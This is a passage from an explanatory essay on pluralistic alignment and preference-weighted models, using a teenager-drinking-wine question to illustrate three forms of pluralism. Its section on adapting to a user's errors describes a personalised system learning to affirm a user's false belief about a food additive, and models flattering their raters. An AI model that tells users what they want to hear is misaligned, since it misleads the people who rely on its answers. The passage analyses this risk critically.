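*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly for serving different people differently, because people disagree about values and a model aligned with an average of their preferences may represent nobody well. It describes three forms a pluralistic model could take. The question of whether parents should let a sixteen-year-old drink wine at dinner can illustrate all three.

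- An **Overton pluralistic** model presents the range of reasonable views in one answer, including those of parents who allow it and those who do not. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- A **steerably pluralistic** model answers from a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a strict parent or a religious tradition.
- A **distributionally pluralistic** model gives different answers on different occasions, in proportion to how common they are in some population. If 30 per cent of the population would say yes, so would about 30 per cent of its answers.

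Only the steerable form resembles a preference-conditioned model, and only partly. A vector can express a perspective only through the objectives the developer chose, and a religious tradition, for example, can't be reduced to a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. An ordinary model with one fixed trade-off can give everyone an Overton answer, which may also be better for people who can't rank the options, since it shows them the conflict without deciding it for them. A conditioned model could approximate the distributional form by sampling a new vector for each request from the weights found in a population. This would help a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but it wouldn't help a parent who wants advice, because the answer would depend on a random draw.

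Pluralism is therefore a good argument against imposing one contested view, but a weaker argument for giving users a slider. It also does not solve the problem of floors, because somebody still has to decide which views count as reasonable.

### Adapting to a user's errors

Cheng and colleagues warn that fine-grained personalisation could reinforce a user's existing biases and create echo chambers. They did not measure this risk, but it could arise from their own method of learning from scored examples. Suppose a user believes that a harmless food additive causes illness and gives high scores to answers that agree. The system will choose the utility function that best reproduces those scores. Later answers will then tend to support the belief, and any further scores the user gives them will seem to confirm the choice of function.

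Even a fixed model trained on many people's ratings can learn to flatter all of them. But it can reflect only errors that are common among its raters, whereas a personalised model can also learn errors peculiar to a single user.

The danger of letting users set weights depends on which objectives they control. A shorter or warmer answer need not make different claims. Letting users lower the weight on accuracy is riskier, even though they are often the ones harmed by a false answer, because people who need to ask a question are poorly placed to notice when the answer is wrong. A user who sets agreeableness to 0.9 and accuracy to 0.1 may think they are only choosing a tone. A developer can avoid this confusion by keeping accuracy out of the preference vector and letting users decide only how the model delivers unwelcome facts.
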